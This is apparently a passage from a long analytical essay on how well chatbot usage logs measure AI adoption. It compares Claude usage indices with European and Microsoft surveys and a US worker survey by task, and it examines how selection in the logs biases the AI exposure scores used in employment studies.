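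Users in countries with lower Claude use also give Claude more autonomy on average. This may again reflect who the users are. In August 2025, programming made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Requests to build complete websites and web applications were about twice as common in India as in the rest of the world. Building a website is one of the tasks where users leave the most decisions to Claude. If such requests average 3.8 on the autonomy scale and all others average 3.2, a country where they make up 40% of use will average 3.44, and one where they make up 10% will average 3.26.

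Differences in tasks are probably not the whole explanation, since Anthropic reports that Claude use tends to be more automated in lower-income countries even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. That adjustment doesn't account for differences between users, however. A student with a program due tomorrow and a professional who has to maintain one for years may both ask for help with the same bug, but the student has less reason to discuss the solution.

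Patterns across countries can also reverse within a country. Task success rates are lower in countries where users write more sophisticated prompts, but higher in US states where they do. The correlation across states disappears after controlling for other measures. Neither result shows whether a particular person would succeed more often by writing more sophisticated prompts.

Following the same countries over time would be a better test of national habits. If the coursework share and autonomy scores fall in Indonesia or India as more people start using Claude, the mix of users probably explains the earlier high levels. If they stay high after use has spread widely, local schools, jobs or attitudes become a more likely explanation.

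### Will US states converge?

In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person could become roughly equal across US states in two to five years. Earlier technologies of similar economic importance took about half a century to spread across the country. The estimate was based on only two weeks of data, one in August 2025 and one in November.

Anthropic's model assumes that every state's index moves towards 1 by the same proportion each quarter, measured in logarithms:

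ln(index in November) = β × ln(index in August)

If β is 1, the indices don't change. If β is 0.77, each state's index keeps 77% of its logarithmic distance from 1 each quarter. Utah's index was 3.78 in August, so the model predicts 3.78^0.77, or about 2.8, after one quarter and about 2.2 after two.

To estimate β, Anthropic fitted a line through the states' August and November figures. The time needed to close 90% of the gap is ln(0.1)/ln(β) quarters:

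| Method | β | Time to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.77 | 2.2 years |
| With an instrument, weighted by population | 0.86 | 3.8 years |
| With an instrument, unweighted | 0.89 | 4.9 years |
| Anthropic's benchmark for 20th-century technologies | 0.99 | 57 years |

"Roughly equal" is a fair description of the result. After 90% of the gap had closed, Utah would still have an index of about 1.14.

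Ordinary regression can find convergence where there is none. Suppose no state's underlying use changes, but some happen to have an unusually busy week in August. They will rank high in August and fall back in November, while states with an unusually quiet August week will rise. The states will appear to converge, although the only thing that has changed is which of them had an unusual week. Statisticians call the effect on β attenuation:

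estimated β = true β × (lasting variation / total variation in August)

If 23% of the variation in August was temporary, a true β of 1 would produce an estimate of 0.77.

Sampling error alone is too small to make 23% of the variance between states temporary. The August indices suggest that the logarithms of states' figures had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a typical state's figure would have to be off by almost 30%. Even for Vermont, which had only 430 conversations in the sample, the standard error from sampling was about 5%. But other things can also distort a single week's figures, such as the start of a university term, a few very heavy users or automated abuse. Anthropic excluded Wyoming from its November analysis because of abusive traffic.

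To reduce this problem, Anthropic used an instrument, a variable that predicts a state's August use but shouldn't share the temporary errors in the August data. The instrument was how closely the state's mix of jobs matches the tasks people bring to Claude. Anthropic first predicted each state's August index from its mix of jobs, then compared that prediction with the November index. An odd week in August can't change a state's official employment figures, so it has much less influence on the result.

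This gave slower convergence, with β between 0.86 and 0.89, but the estimates were less precise. Only the 0.89 estimate was statistically distinguishable from 1, and only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The weighted estimate of 0.86 was therefore compatible with no convergence.

Even with the instrument, the model still assumes that every state's index will converge to 1, but jobs explain nearly two thirds of the differences between states. If Virginia keeps its large share of programmers, its Claude use may settle well above the average. Two weeks of data can't show whether the gaps between states are closing completely or only shrinking to match differences in their workforces.

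Later data showed slower convergence, and Anthropic revised its estimate to five to nine years using the February 2026 sample. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 30% of population-adjusted use in August and 24% in February, but most of that drop seems to have come early in the period.

Temporary variation could explain part of the slowdown. Suppose nothing lasting changed and 23% of the August variation was temporary. Comparing August with November would then give a β of 0.77 for one quarter. Comparing August with February would also give 0.77, but over two quarters, or about 0.88 per quarter. The estimated time to close 90% of the gap would double from 2.2 to 4.4 years just because the samples are further apart.

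Countries showed no such convergence. The top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted Claude use rose from 45% to 48% between the November and February samples. The main text of the June 2026 edition gives no new estimate for states or countries.

Even if states' use of Claude converges, their overall use of AI may not. People in low-use states may be switching from ChatGPT to Claude, which would raise their state's index without adding any AI users.

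### Do surveys agree with the logs?

Unlike the logs, Eurostat's survey includes people who don't use AI. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), the survey reached about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU in 2025, the first year it included questions on generative AI. Eurostat plans its next update for April 2027.

Microsoft's estimates fall between a survey and a usage log. The company uses data from its own software on how many people visit AI products, including other companies' products. According to *Global AI adoption in 2025*, it then adjusts for internet access, population, and the market shares of devices and operating systems to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI.

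The table below compares these measures with the Claude index. Some of the Eurostat figures come from Adapt Worldwide's *AI Model Usage in Europe 2025-2026* (2026) and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025). The figures for use at work come from Euronews (2026), and the estimates in the last column come from Digital Today and Microsoft (2026). A dash means these sources don't give a figure.

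| Country | Used AI, official survey, 2025 | Used AI for work, same survey | Claude index, August 2025 | Microsoft estimate, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 35.4% | 2.26 | 48.6% |
| Denmark | 48% | 27.2% | 2.31 | – |
| Estonia | 47% | 25.1% | 3.11 | – |
| Malta | 47% | 29.6% | 2.83 | – |
| Switzerland | 47% | 34.4% | 2.81 | 37.8% |
| Ireland | 45% | – | 2.26 | 48.4% |
| Netherlands | 45% | 26.6% | 2.56 | – |
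| Cyprus | 44% | – | 2.39 | – |
| France | 37% | – | 1.94 | 47.8% |
| Germany | 32% | – | 1.84 | – |

France and Germany rank below the other eight countries in both the survey and the Claude index. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.45. Without France and Germany, it is about −0.1, so the index does not help rank the top eight. This is a small group, chosen because both figures are available. A wider range of countries would probably show a stronger correlation, because poorer countries tend to have low figures on both measures.

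Norway has the highest adoption in the survey but is tied for the lowest Claude index among the eight leaders. Estonia's index is 38% higher than Norway's, although its adoption is nine percentage points lower. If the survey is right, Estonia has about 64% more Claude conversations per AI user than Norway (3.11/47 compared with 2.26/56). Sampling error in the Claude data is much too small to explain this difference. Estonian AI users may be more likely to choose Claude, perhaps because more of them write software, or those who choose it may use it more than Norwegians do.

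Use at work doesn't explain the order any better. Norway leads on that measure too, while Estonia has the lowest figure of the six countries with data.

Eurostat's survey puts AI adoption at 47% in Switzerland and 37% in France, while Microsoft estimates 38% in Switzerland and 48% in France. Microsoft's data are about a year newer, so French adoption could have risen by 11 points in that time. But it is hard to believe that Swiss adoption fell by nine points while AI use was growing around the world, and Microsoft's own figures show Swiss adoption rising by three points in the latest quarter. At least one of the Swiss estimates must be badly wrong.

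Microsoft's method can produce errors in several ways. AI use may be hard to measure from Microsoft software in countries where many people use AI only on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that some countries lack enough data for their own estimate and are given a regional average. Coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

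The United States' rank depends heavily on the measure. It ranked 6th on the Claude index in August 2025, ahead of every European country. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks it 21st, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates comes first in Microsoft's ranking, with 70.1%, but isn't in the Claude index's top 20. The United States may rank higher on the Claude index because Americans are more likely than people elsewhere to choose an American chatbot that is popular with programmers.

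Türkiye is the most surprising case. Telegrafi's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others, which countries use the most generative AI* reports that it came last of 33 European countries in the survey, with 17% adoption, but Google places the country in its highest tiers for AI use per person. These results are partly compatible, since Google ranks countries worldwide and Microsoft estimates global adoption at only 17.8%, close to Türkiye's 17%. But Google also puts most of Western Europe in its top tiers, and the survey found that adoption in many of those countries was two or three times as high as in Türkiye.

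Google's adjustment for its reach is probably not the main reason, because Turkish accounts for just over 4% of its conversations even before any adjustment, while Türkiye has about 1% of the world's population. The survey's wording may matter more, because it concerns tools that people use to create content such as text, images or code. Someone who asks AI Mode a question while searching Google may not think of that as creating content, or even as using an AI tool. Türkiye could also have a fairly small number of people who use AI heavily. Asking people in a survey whether they use AI answers in search engines, and how often, would help to show which explanation is right.

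## Testing the logs against a national survey of workers

Eurostat's survey covers whether people use AI but not which tasks they use it for, so researchers can't use it to test their most detailed claims from usage logs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers about individual tasks and compared their answers with the logs of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. David Deming, one of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote the first ChatGPT study. The survey and the logs differ greatly on what people do with AI at work, partly because of weaknesses in both.

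### Asking workers about ten tasks

The Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. It copies many of its questions from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Bick and colleagues pooled four waves conducted between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 adults. The task results come from nearly 14,000 workers.

Each worker types in a job title, and software matches it to an official occupation. The survey then shows the ten activities that O*NET rates most important for that occupation. Workers tick the ones they do (4.7 on average). Those who use AI at work then tick the ones it regularly helps them with.

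These answers give an adoption rate for each task. If 200 respondents prepare research reports and 120 of them use AI for this, the adoption rate is 60%, close to the survey's actual figure of 60.7%. The denominator includes the other 80, whose work on reports would not appear in a chat log.

### What a chat share is made of

Bick and colleagues show why a task's chat share isn't an adoption rate. The number of chats about a task depends on how common the task is, what share of the people who do it use AI, and how many chats each use takes:

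chats about task t = prevalence × adoption rate × chats per use

Dividing by the total number of chats gives the chat share:

cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ / C

Here ωₜ is the task's prevalence, aₜ its adoption rate, nₜ the chats per use and C all the chats on the platform.

Suppose 1,000 workers draft contracts, another 1,000 check invoices, and 30% of each group use AI. If a contract takes ten chats and an invoice takes one, the log contains 3,000 chats about contracts and 300 about invoices. Contracts then make up 91% of the chats, even though both tasks are equally common and workers are equally likely to use AI for them. Counting whole conversations would remove much of this difference if each contract took only one conversation.

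A task's prevalence can make its share of chats just as misleading. If 10,000 workers write newsletters and 10% of them use AI, while 500 write patent applications and 90% use AI, newsletters will account for 1,000 chats and patent applications for 450, assuming one chat per user. Newsletters would have more than twice the share of chats, even though their writers are much less likely to use AI.

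Researchers can estimate prevalence by combining O*NET with employment statistics, but this doesn't correct for a platform whose users differ from the workforce.

### The data needed for a productivity estimate

In the simple model that Bick and colleagues use, AI raises total output by:

gain = sum over tasks of (ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ)

The new term, gₜ, is how much more productive a worker becomes by using AI for the task. If every use takes the same number of chats, a task's chat share equals its share of all AI-assisted work, or ωₜ × aₜ / a, where a is the average adoption rate across all work. The formula then becomes:

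gain = a × sum over tasks of (cₜ × gₜ)

Researchers can therefore use chat shares in a productivity estimate if they also have the gain for each task, perhaps from randomised trials, and an average adoption rate from a survey that includes non-users.

When the number of chats per use differs between tasks, researchers also have to divide each task's chat share by its chats per use and rescale the results to add up to 100%. In the contract example, this turns 91% and 9% into 50% each. Suppose AI makes contract drafting 10% more productive and invoice checking 50% more productive, and the average adoption rate is 20%. The total gain is 2.7% with the uncorrected shares and 6% with the corrected ones.

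The share of workers who use AI overstates the average adoption rate across tasks. A column summarising the study, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that the share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. A worker who uses AI for one task out of five counts fully towards the 45%. The distribution of adoption rates across tasks implies that workers use AI for only about 20% of their tasks, so putting 45% into the formula would more than double the estimated gain.

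Tamkin and McCrory didn't need a current adoption rate for their productivity estimate because they assumed that everyone would eventually use AI for the tasks it can speed up. In the survey, no task had an adoption rate above 70%.

### Comparing 332 activities

Bick and colleagues converted the survey data into shares as well, so that they could compare it with the logs. They counted each case of a worker using AI for an activity once, then divided each activity's count by the total. They compared the shares across O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, then across 37 broader categories and nine very broad ones.

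| Sources compared | Correlation, 332 activities | Rank correlation, 332 activities | Correlation, 37 categories | Correlation, 9 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
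| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

At the most detailed level, every ordinary correlation is below 0.4, including those between platforms. The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the activities, are much higher. Ordinary correlations also depend on the size of each share, so a few very large shares can dominate them. The sources put the activities in a moderately similar order but differ on how common each one is. The platforms' rankings are also closer to one another than any of them is to the survey's. Since the platforms' users differ a good deal, this suggests that some of the gap between the logs and the survey comes from how the logs are made, not just from whose use they record.

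AI use is far more concentrated in a few activities in the chat logs than in the survey. The top ten activities account for 53% of use in the ChatGPT data, 46% in the Claude data and 61% in the Copilot data, compared with 22% in the survey. Editing makes up 15.1% of ChatGPT messages but 0.1% of AI use in the survey. Bick and colleagues measure the total disagreement between the logs and the survey by squaring the gap for each activity and adding up the squares. For ChatGPT, the total is 446 squared percentage points, and editing contributes about 225 (15.0²), or about half.

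The Copilot conversations, from 2024, and the Claude figures, from a March 2025 release, are also older than the survey. But age is probably not the main problem, because the ChatGPT figures come from a February 2026 release and match the survey hardly any better than Copilot's. For Claude, Bick and colleagues also had to convert O*NET tasks into activities, splitting a task's share evenly when it belonged to more than one, which may have added some error.

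### Why ChatGPT seems to do so much editing

The next table shows the activity with the largest share in each source.

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems and software | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
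| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. Far more people edit documents at work, but O*NET tasks describe both what someone does and what it is for, so editing usually appears as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

A classifier can identify what a user is doing, but often not why. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing data for a research project. The matching activity in O*NET's list for economics professors is "Research topics in area of expertise". Without the user's occupation, a classifier may choose a general data-analysis activity, which O*NET doesn't list for that job. If this happens in many occupations, a few generic activities will include chats that belong under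 hundreds of other activities.

This would lead the logs to overstate a few activities by a lot and understate many by a little, which is what Bick and colleagues found. Among the activities that the logs overstate, the ten with the largest gaps account for 96–99% of the squared disagreement with the survey, compared with only 65–67% for the top ten among those that the logs understate.

Still, over-assignment to generic activities can't explain everything, because the platforms overstate different activities. Editing makes up 15.1% of ChatGPT use but 1.6% of Copilot use. The Claude data contain a lot of system design, probably because many of Claude's users are programmers. Copilot was part of a search engine and its logs mix work with leisure, so we would expect them to show a lot of information gathering. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that differences between user populations may contribute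 and that they can't say how much.

The survey and the log can also both be correct but label the same task differently. Suppose a manager asks ChatGPT to tidy up a memo about new shift patterns. In the survey, the manager may say that AI helps with directing operations, while the classifier records the request as editing. "Editing" is probably the more useful label for someone studying what chatbots do. But a researcher who uses O*NET to infer from that label whose job the chat belongs to would wrongly attribute the manager's memo to editors. Knowing the user's occupation would help with this, but not with messages that concern someone else's job, which OpenAI found to be common among ChatGPT Business users.

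Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activities instead of O*NET's detailed tasks. In earlier waves of their survey, they asked about such activities and found that AI helped most often with writing, which also appears to be the most common use in the ChatGPT logs. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College about ten kinds of academic use and also found that their answers broadly matched the Claude and ChatGPT logs.

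### What broader categories repair

Merging detailed activities into broader categories removes errors caused by confusing similar activities. If a classifier mistakes one kind of document preparation for another, the total for a broad category containing both stays the same. With 37 categories instead of 332, the correlation with the survey rises from 0.11 to 0.54 for ChatGPT and from 0.34 to 0.54 for Claude.

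Merging the 37 categories into nine helps very little. With only nine points, a correlation of 0.58 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Merging also doesn't correct a chat assigned to the wrong broad category. If editing and directing operations belong to different broad categories, the manager's memo will still count as editing.

Copilot hardly moves closer to the survey at any level, so confusion between similar activities can't explain most of its disagreement. Other possible causes include its many leisure users and the age of the data. ChatGPT and Claude have a correlation of 0.94 with each other over the nine categories. This agreement is reassuring about the broad mix of requests that chatbots receive, but the two could share a bias, since both agree much less well with the workers in the survey.

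### Wide but shallow adoption

Because the survey includes non-users, it can show how far AI has spread among people who do the same work. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it. Adoption is lower for individual tasks. More than 40% of tasks have an adoption rate above 20%, and fewer than 3% have a rate above 50%.

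Bick and colleagues call this widespread but shallow. Google described AI use in similar words but measured depth by the share of an occupation's tasks with at least 25 Gemini users. AI use in a large occupation could therefore count as deep by Google's measure even if the occupation's adoption rate in the survey were near zero.

Even in the occupations with the highest adoption, workers use AI for different tasks. About 79% of software developers use it at work, but the share who use it for any single task is only moderate, far below 79%. For example, one developer may use AI to design a system and another to read technical documents.

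Workers who do the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. The task accounts for only about 11% of the variation, and adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%. Accounting for each worker's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%. Two accountants with the same duties may therefore differ more in their AI use than the average accountant differs from the average teacher.

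Some of the 44% may come from how people fill in surveys. About 7% of workers said they did all ten tasks on their list. Many probably do, but someone who ticks every box to finish quickly will look like a person who uses AI for everything. Such answers would exaggerate the differences between workers.

Bick and colleagues think learning helps explain these differences, because someone who has worked out how to use AI for one task can easily try it on another. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. But early users may have been keener from the start, and the same problem makes it hard to tell whether Claude users improve with practice.

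To deal with this, the researchers predicted each worker's AI use on their other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. Someone whose other tasks are mostly ones that people do with AI has had more reason to learn to use it, whatever their personality. When a worker's AI use on other tasks was 10 percentage points higher because of what those tasks were, their use for the task in question was 5 to 7 points higher. This supports the learning explanation only if keen users don't end up with different tasks from their colleagues. The researchers also compared people within the same detailed occupation, where this is less likely, but their tasks were so similar that the result was too imprecise to be useful.

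Chatbot logs can miss low adoption in office work. Office and administrative support had one of the higher scores in Microsoft's Copilot study, but in the survey, only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants and 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use AI at work. These results are compatible, because chatbots may be good at office tasks that most office staff do without them. Bick and colleagues suggest confidential records, fixed procedures and weak incentives as possible reasons for the low adoption.

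### Weaknesses of the survey

The survey has a selection problem too. Its respondents come from a panel of about 15 million people who signed up online to take paid surveys. The researchers used quotas and weights to match the sample to official figures for age, education, occupation and other characteristics. After weighting, the mix of industries is also close to the official one. In an earlier comparison, ChatGPT use in this survey was similar to use in a survey that selected addresses at random.

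These checks are encouraging, but people who take web surveys may still be more comfortable with technology than others in the same job. Among graduates in the sample, the most over-represented field of study was computing, mathematics and statistics. This bias is probably worst in manual jobs, where many people rarely sit at a computer. In the survey, 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use generative AI at work. These figures seem too high, although such workers may well ask a chatbot about a faulty machine.

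Small samples add to the uncertainty, because the published rates cover occupations and tasks with as few as 20 respondents. With that few, the margin of error can reach 22 percentage points, and a task with no reported AI use could still have a true adoption rate of up to about 14%.

The limit of ten tasks also affects the comparison with the logs. Fixing a printer is unlikely to be among a school secretary's ten most important tasks, so the survey's task results would omit the printer conversation, while the logs would include it as computing work. Editing often misses the top ten too, which helps explain its share of only 0.1%. Bick and colleagues found that the shortened lists preserve the overall mix of work fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88 between the survey's task shares and those based on O*NET's full lists. But AI use could still be higher among the omitted minor tasks, especially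 if people use chatbots for chores they want to finish quickly.

The task question also doesn't measure how heavily people use AI. Someone who uses it for reports once a week gives the same answer as someone who does so fifty times a day. Logs measure this much better, and they could supply the number of chats per use that the productivity formula needs.

A newer problem with online surveys is that respondents can have AI answer for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked participants on two recruitment platforms whether AI had helped them fill in a survey. On MTurk, 38.8% said yes, compared with none on Prolific, so data quality can differ greatly between panels. Bick and colleagues remove people who answer too quickly or appear to be bots, but these filters may not catch everyone who uses AI.

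### Do people report their AI use accurately?

A bigger concern is that respondents may not know how they use AI, or may not want to say. In *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026), about 60% of 338 university students reported using AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The public broadcaster KQED points out that the students may instead have overestimated their peers' use, or that both may be true. Without a log of the students' AI use, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap is underreporting.

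Workers might also exaggerate. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studied product managers at Microsoft, which strongly encourages its staff to use AI. One participant complained that colleagues were publicising trivial uses of AI to appear relevant. The researchers compared how often people said they used AI with the number of queries in their Microsoft 365 Copilot logs, and found a rank correlation of only 0.37.

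The answers could still be mostly right, because the question covered all generative AI tools and the log covered only one. Also, 62% of the non-managerial staff chose the top category, daily or almost daily, which includes both someone with five queries a day and someone with a hundred.

People seem to have particular trouble describing what they use AI for. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people ranked the ways they used chatbots for personal questions, then shared their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages. A classifier sorted the messages into eight roles, such as making a decision for the user or laying out the considerations on each side. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role, and random guessing would have produced six or seven.

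Participants also tended to underestimate how much they delegated. Having the AI make a decision was the most common role in their messages, but they ranked it third, behind having it lay out considerations, which was actually second to last. Some participants may have understood the roles differently from the classifier, although 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis reflected how they used AI. The study concerned personal questions, but workers could make similar mistakes about how much they delegate, so a survey that asks whether they hand over decisions to AI may mostly measure how they like to see themselves.

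People are more reliable about whether they used AI at all. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly gave some students access to AI for a learning task. Access raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points in the ChatGPT account records and by 60.9 points in the students' own reports. The students were allowed to use AI and knew that the researchers had provided the accounts, so they had little reason to hide their use, unlike employees whose company forbids chatbots.

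Logs record a request whether or not the user would admit to it, so their advantage over surveys is greatest when workers are more tempted to misreport some tasks than others. Suppose 60% of workers use AI to summarise documents and 60% use it to write staff appraisals. If 90% of the first group admit it but only half of the second do, a survey will show adoption rates of 54% and 30%. The task rankings in the national survey are fairly stable from one wave to the next, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76, which suggests that random error is modest. But this stability doesn't rule out misreporting, because workers would probably be just as embarrassed about appraisals in every wave.

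Workers don't notice some of the AI use that chat logs don't record. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared European workers' reports of generative AI use in 2024 with what their employers said about AI. In some countries and industries, many firms reported using AI but few workers did, probably because the AI ran in the background. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but the share of workers who reported using it was about half as high in Slovenia. In other countries and industries, workers reported more use than their firms' answers suggested, probably because some people used chatbots on their own initiative.

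Browser histories avoid some problems of both surveys and company logs. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a project where 499 students and 455 members of the public shared up to 90 days of their browsing. Such data doesn't rely on anyone's memory, can include people who never visit a chatbot, and can cover every AI company's website. But the participants all used Google Chrome and agreed to share their histories, which many people would refuse to do. The histories also leave out chatbot apps on phones.

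## What happens when log-based scores enter labour-market studies

Economists also use the logs to study employment. They turn the conversations matched to each occupation into an exposure score, then check whether occupations with high scores have lost workers. Any selection in the log can therefore affect the result. Yin and Ogut (2026) found in *Who Uses AI?* that switching the source of the conversations can nearly double the estimated effect on employment. They also proposed a correction, but it has serious problems.

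### Anthropic's observed exposure

Many exposure scores start from a capability rubric, a set of rules for rating whether AI could help with a task. A widely used one, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, scores a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on whether anyone uses AI for the task. For example, authorising drug refills scores 1, but Anthropic's economists have not seen Claude do it.

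Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined this rubric with Claude usage data from August and November 2025 to create a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts as covered if the rubric rates it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

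Suppose a school secretary spends 30% of the week on letters, 20% on data entry and 50% at the front desk. If people work with Claude on letters, and businesses automate data entry through the API, the score is 35% (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1). Unlike the effective AI coverage in Anthropic's January report, this measure doesn't include success rates.

Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks and bartenders, because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data. Across computing occupations, the rubric rates 94% of tasks as feasible, but observed exposure is 33%.

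### What the employment studies found

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with unemployment among those scoring zero. The gap has barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that they could have detected a change of about one percentage point, so a smaller effect is possible. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. (Early copies of the paper had the labels reversed on the chart of this result, which Anthropic corrected three days after publication, according to TechInformed.)

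Massenkoff and McCrory also compared the scores with official US projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Each extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure was associated with 0.6 points less projected growth. Scores based on the rubric alone had no such relationship. They consider this some validation of their measure, but projections are forecasts, so the result doesn't show that AI has slowed the growth of any occupation.

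Other researchers use Anthropic's automation and augmentation labels. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied US payroll records from ADP. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, mostly where people used AI to automate work. Chandar told Big Think that the difference between automation and augmentation had surprised the team. The August 2026 version of the paper put the gap for young workers at 19%, but found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

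In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, employment has fallen or grown more slowly in occupations where automation makes up a larger share of Claude's use. There is no clear pattern for the augmentation share.

Ratios such as the automation share are less distorted than conversation counts when the logs over-represent some occupations. If accounting conversations are ten times as common in Claude's logs as they would be in a representative sample, but 40% are automated either way, the automation share for accounting is still 40%. The share can still be wrong if the accountants who use Claude delegate more than other accountants, or if many of the conversations come from people who aren't accountants.

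The cause of the decline among young workers is also in dispute. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that attributing the decline to AI is a mistake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their own results as early indicators rather than causal estimates. The pattern weakens when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

Researchers outside universities and AI companies are also starting to use Claude data. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, uses it to study wages and employment in 321 occupations. Bick and colleagues say the exposure measures in several papers, including this one and Massenkoff and McCrory's, are likely to be inaccurate because classifiers assign too many chats to generic tasks. Yin and Ogut's objection would apply even if every chat were labelled correctly.

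### Measuring representation

Yin and Ogut define an occupation's representation as its share of a platform's conversations divided by its share of employment:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

In February 2026, computing tasks made up 32% of Claude.ai conversations, while computing occupations made up 3.4% of US employment, which gives a representation ratio of about 9.4. For food preparation, the shares were 0.7% and 8.8%, a ratio of about 0.08.

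| Occupational group | Share of US employment | Share of Claude.ai conversations | ψ, Claude.ai | Share of API records | ψ, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32% | 9.4 | 52% | 15 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
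| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

ψ measures which tasks appear in the conversations, but Yin and Ogut treat it as a measure of who uses the platform. The two differ greatly for managers, who were over-represented in Anthropic's survey but whose ψ of 0.6 suggests that they are under-represented among Claude's users. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for tasks other than management.

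### How selection changes an estimate

Yin and Ogut write the score that a platform gives an occupation as:

score = ψ × E + η + u

Here E is the occupation's true exposure, the share of its work where AI can replace or assist a worker at comparable quality. The term η covers selection within the occupation, since people may bring some tasks to the platform more often than other tasks, and u is random error.

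If true exposure were 0.6 in computing and 0.2 in food preparation, the ψ × E terms would be 5.6 and 0.016. Computing would then appear to have about 350 times the exposure of food preparation, instead of three times.

An economist then uses the score in a regression to estimate β, the effect of true exposure on an outcome such as employment. Instead of β, a very large sample would give:

estimate = β × λ × κ / (λ² × κ + 1)

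In this formula, λ is how much the score rises on average when true exposure rises by one unit. κ is the size of the variation in true exposure relative to the variation in the score that is unrelated to true exposure, so a higher κ means a less noisy score.

Suppose the true β is −0.20 and κ is 4. With a λ of 1, the estimate is −0.16, because noise in the score biases it toward zero. On a platform where highly exposed occupations are overrepresented and λ is 2, the estimate is −0.2 × 2 × 4 / (2² × 4 + 1), or about −0.09. Two studies of the same workers would get estimates that differ by a factor of 1.7 because they used different platforms.

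Collecting more conversations makes u smaller, but it doesn't affect ψ, so the two economists would still disagree.

### One regression, ten scores

Yin and Ogut ran the same regression with ten different scores to see how much this matters. They used 13.1 million person-year records from the 2015 to 2024 American Community Survey, a large government survey. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with high and low scores. The regression controls for occupation, state, year and personal characteristics such as age and education.

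Five of the scores are each occupation's share of Claude conversations, from the chat product or the API at different dates. Three are versions of Massenkoff and McCrory's composite of rubric and usage. The other two are Microsoft's Copilot applicability score and a reweighted version of it. The table gives the change in employment, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

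| Score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai share, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai share, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Claude.ai share, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| API share, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| API share, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Claude composite | −0.139 | −0.003 |
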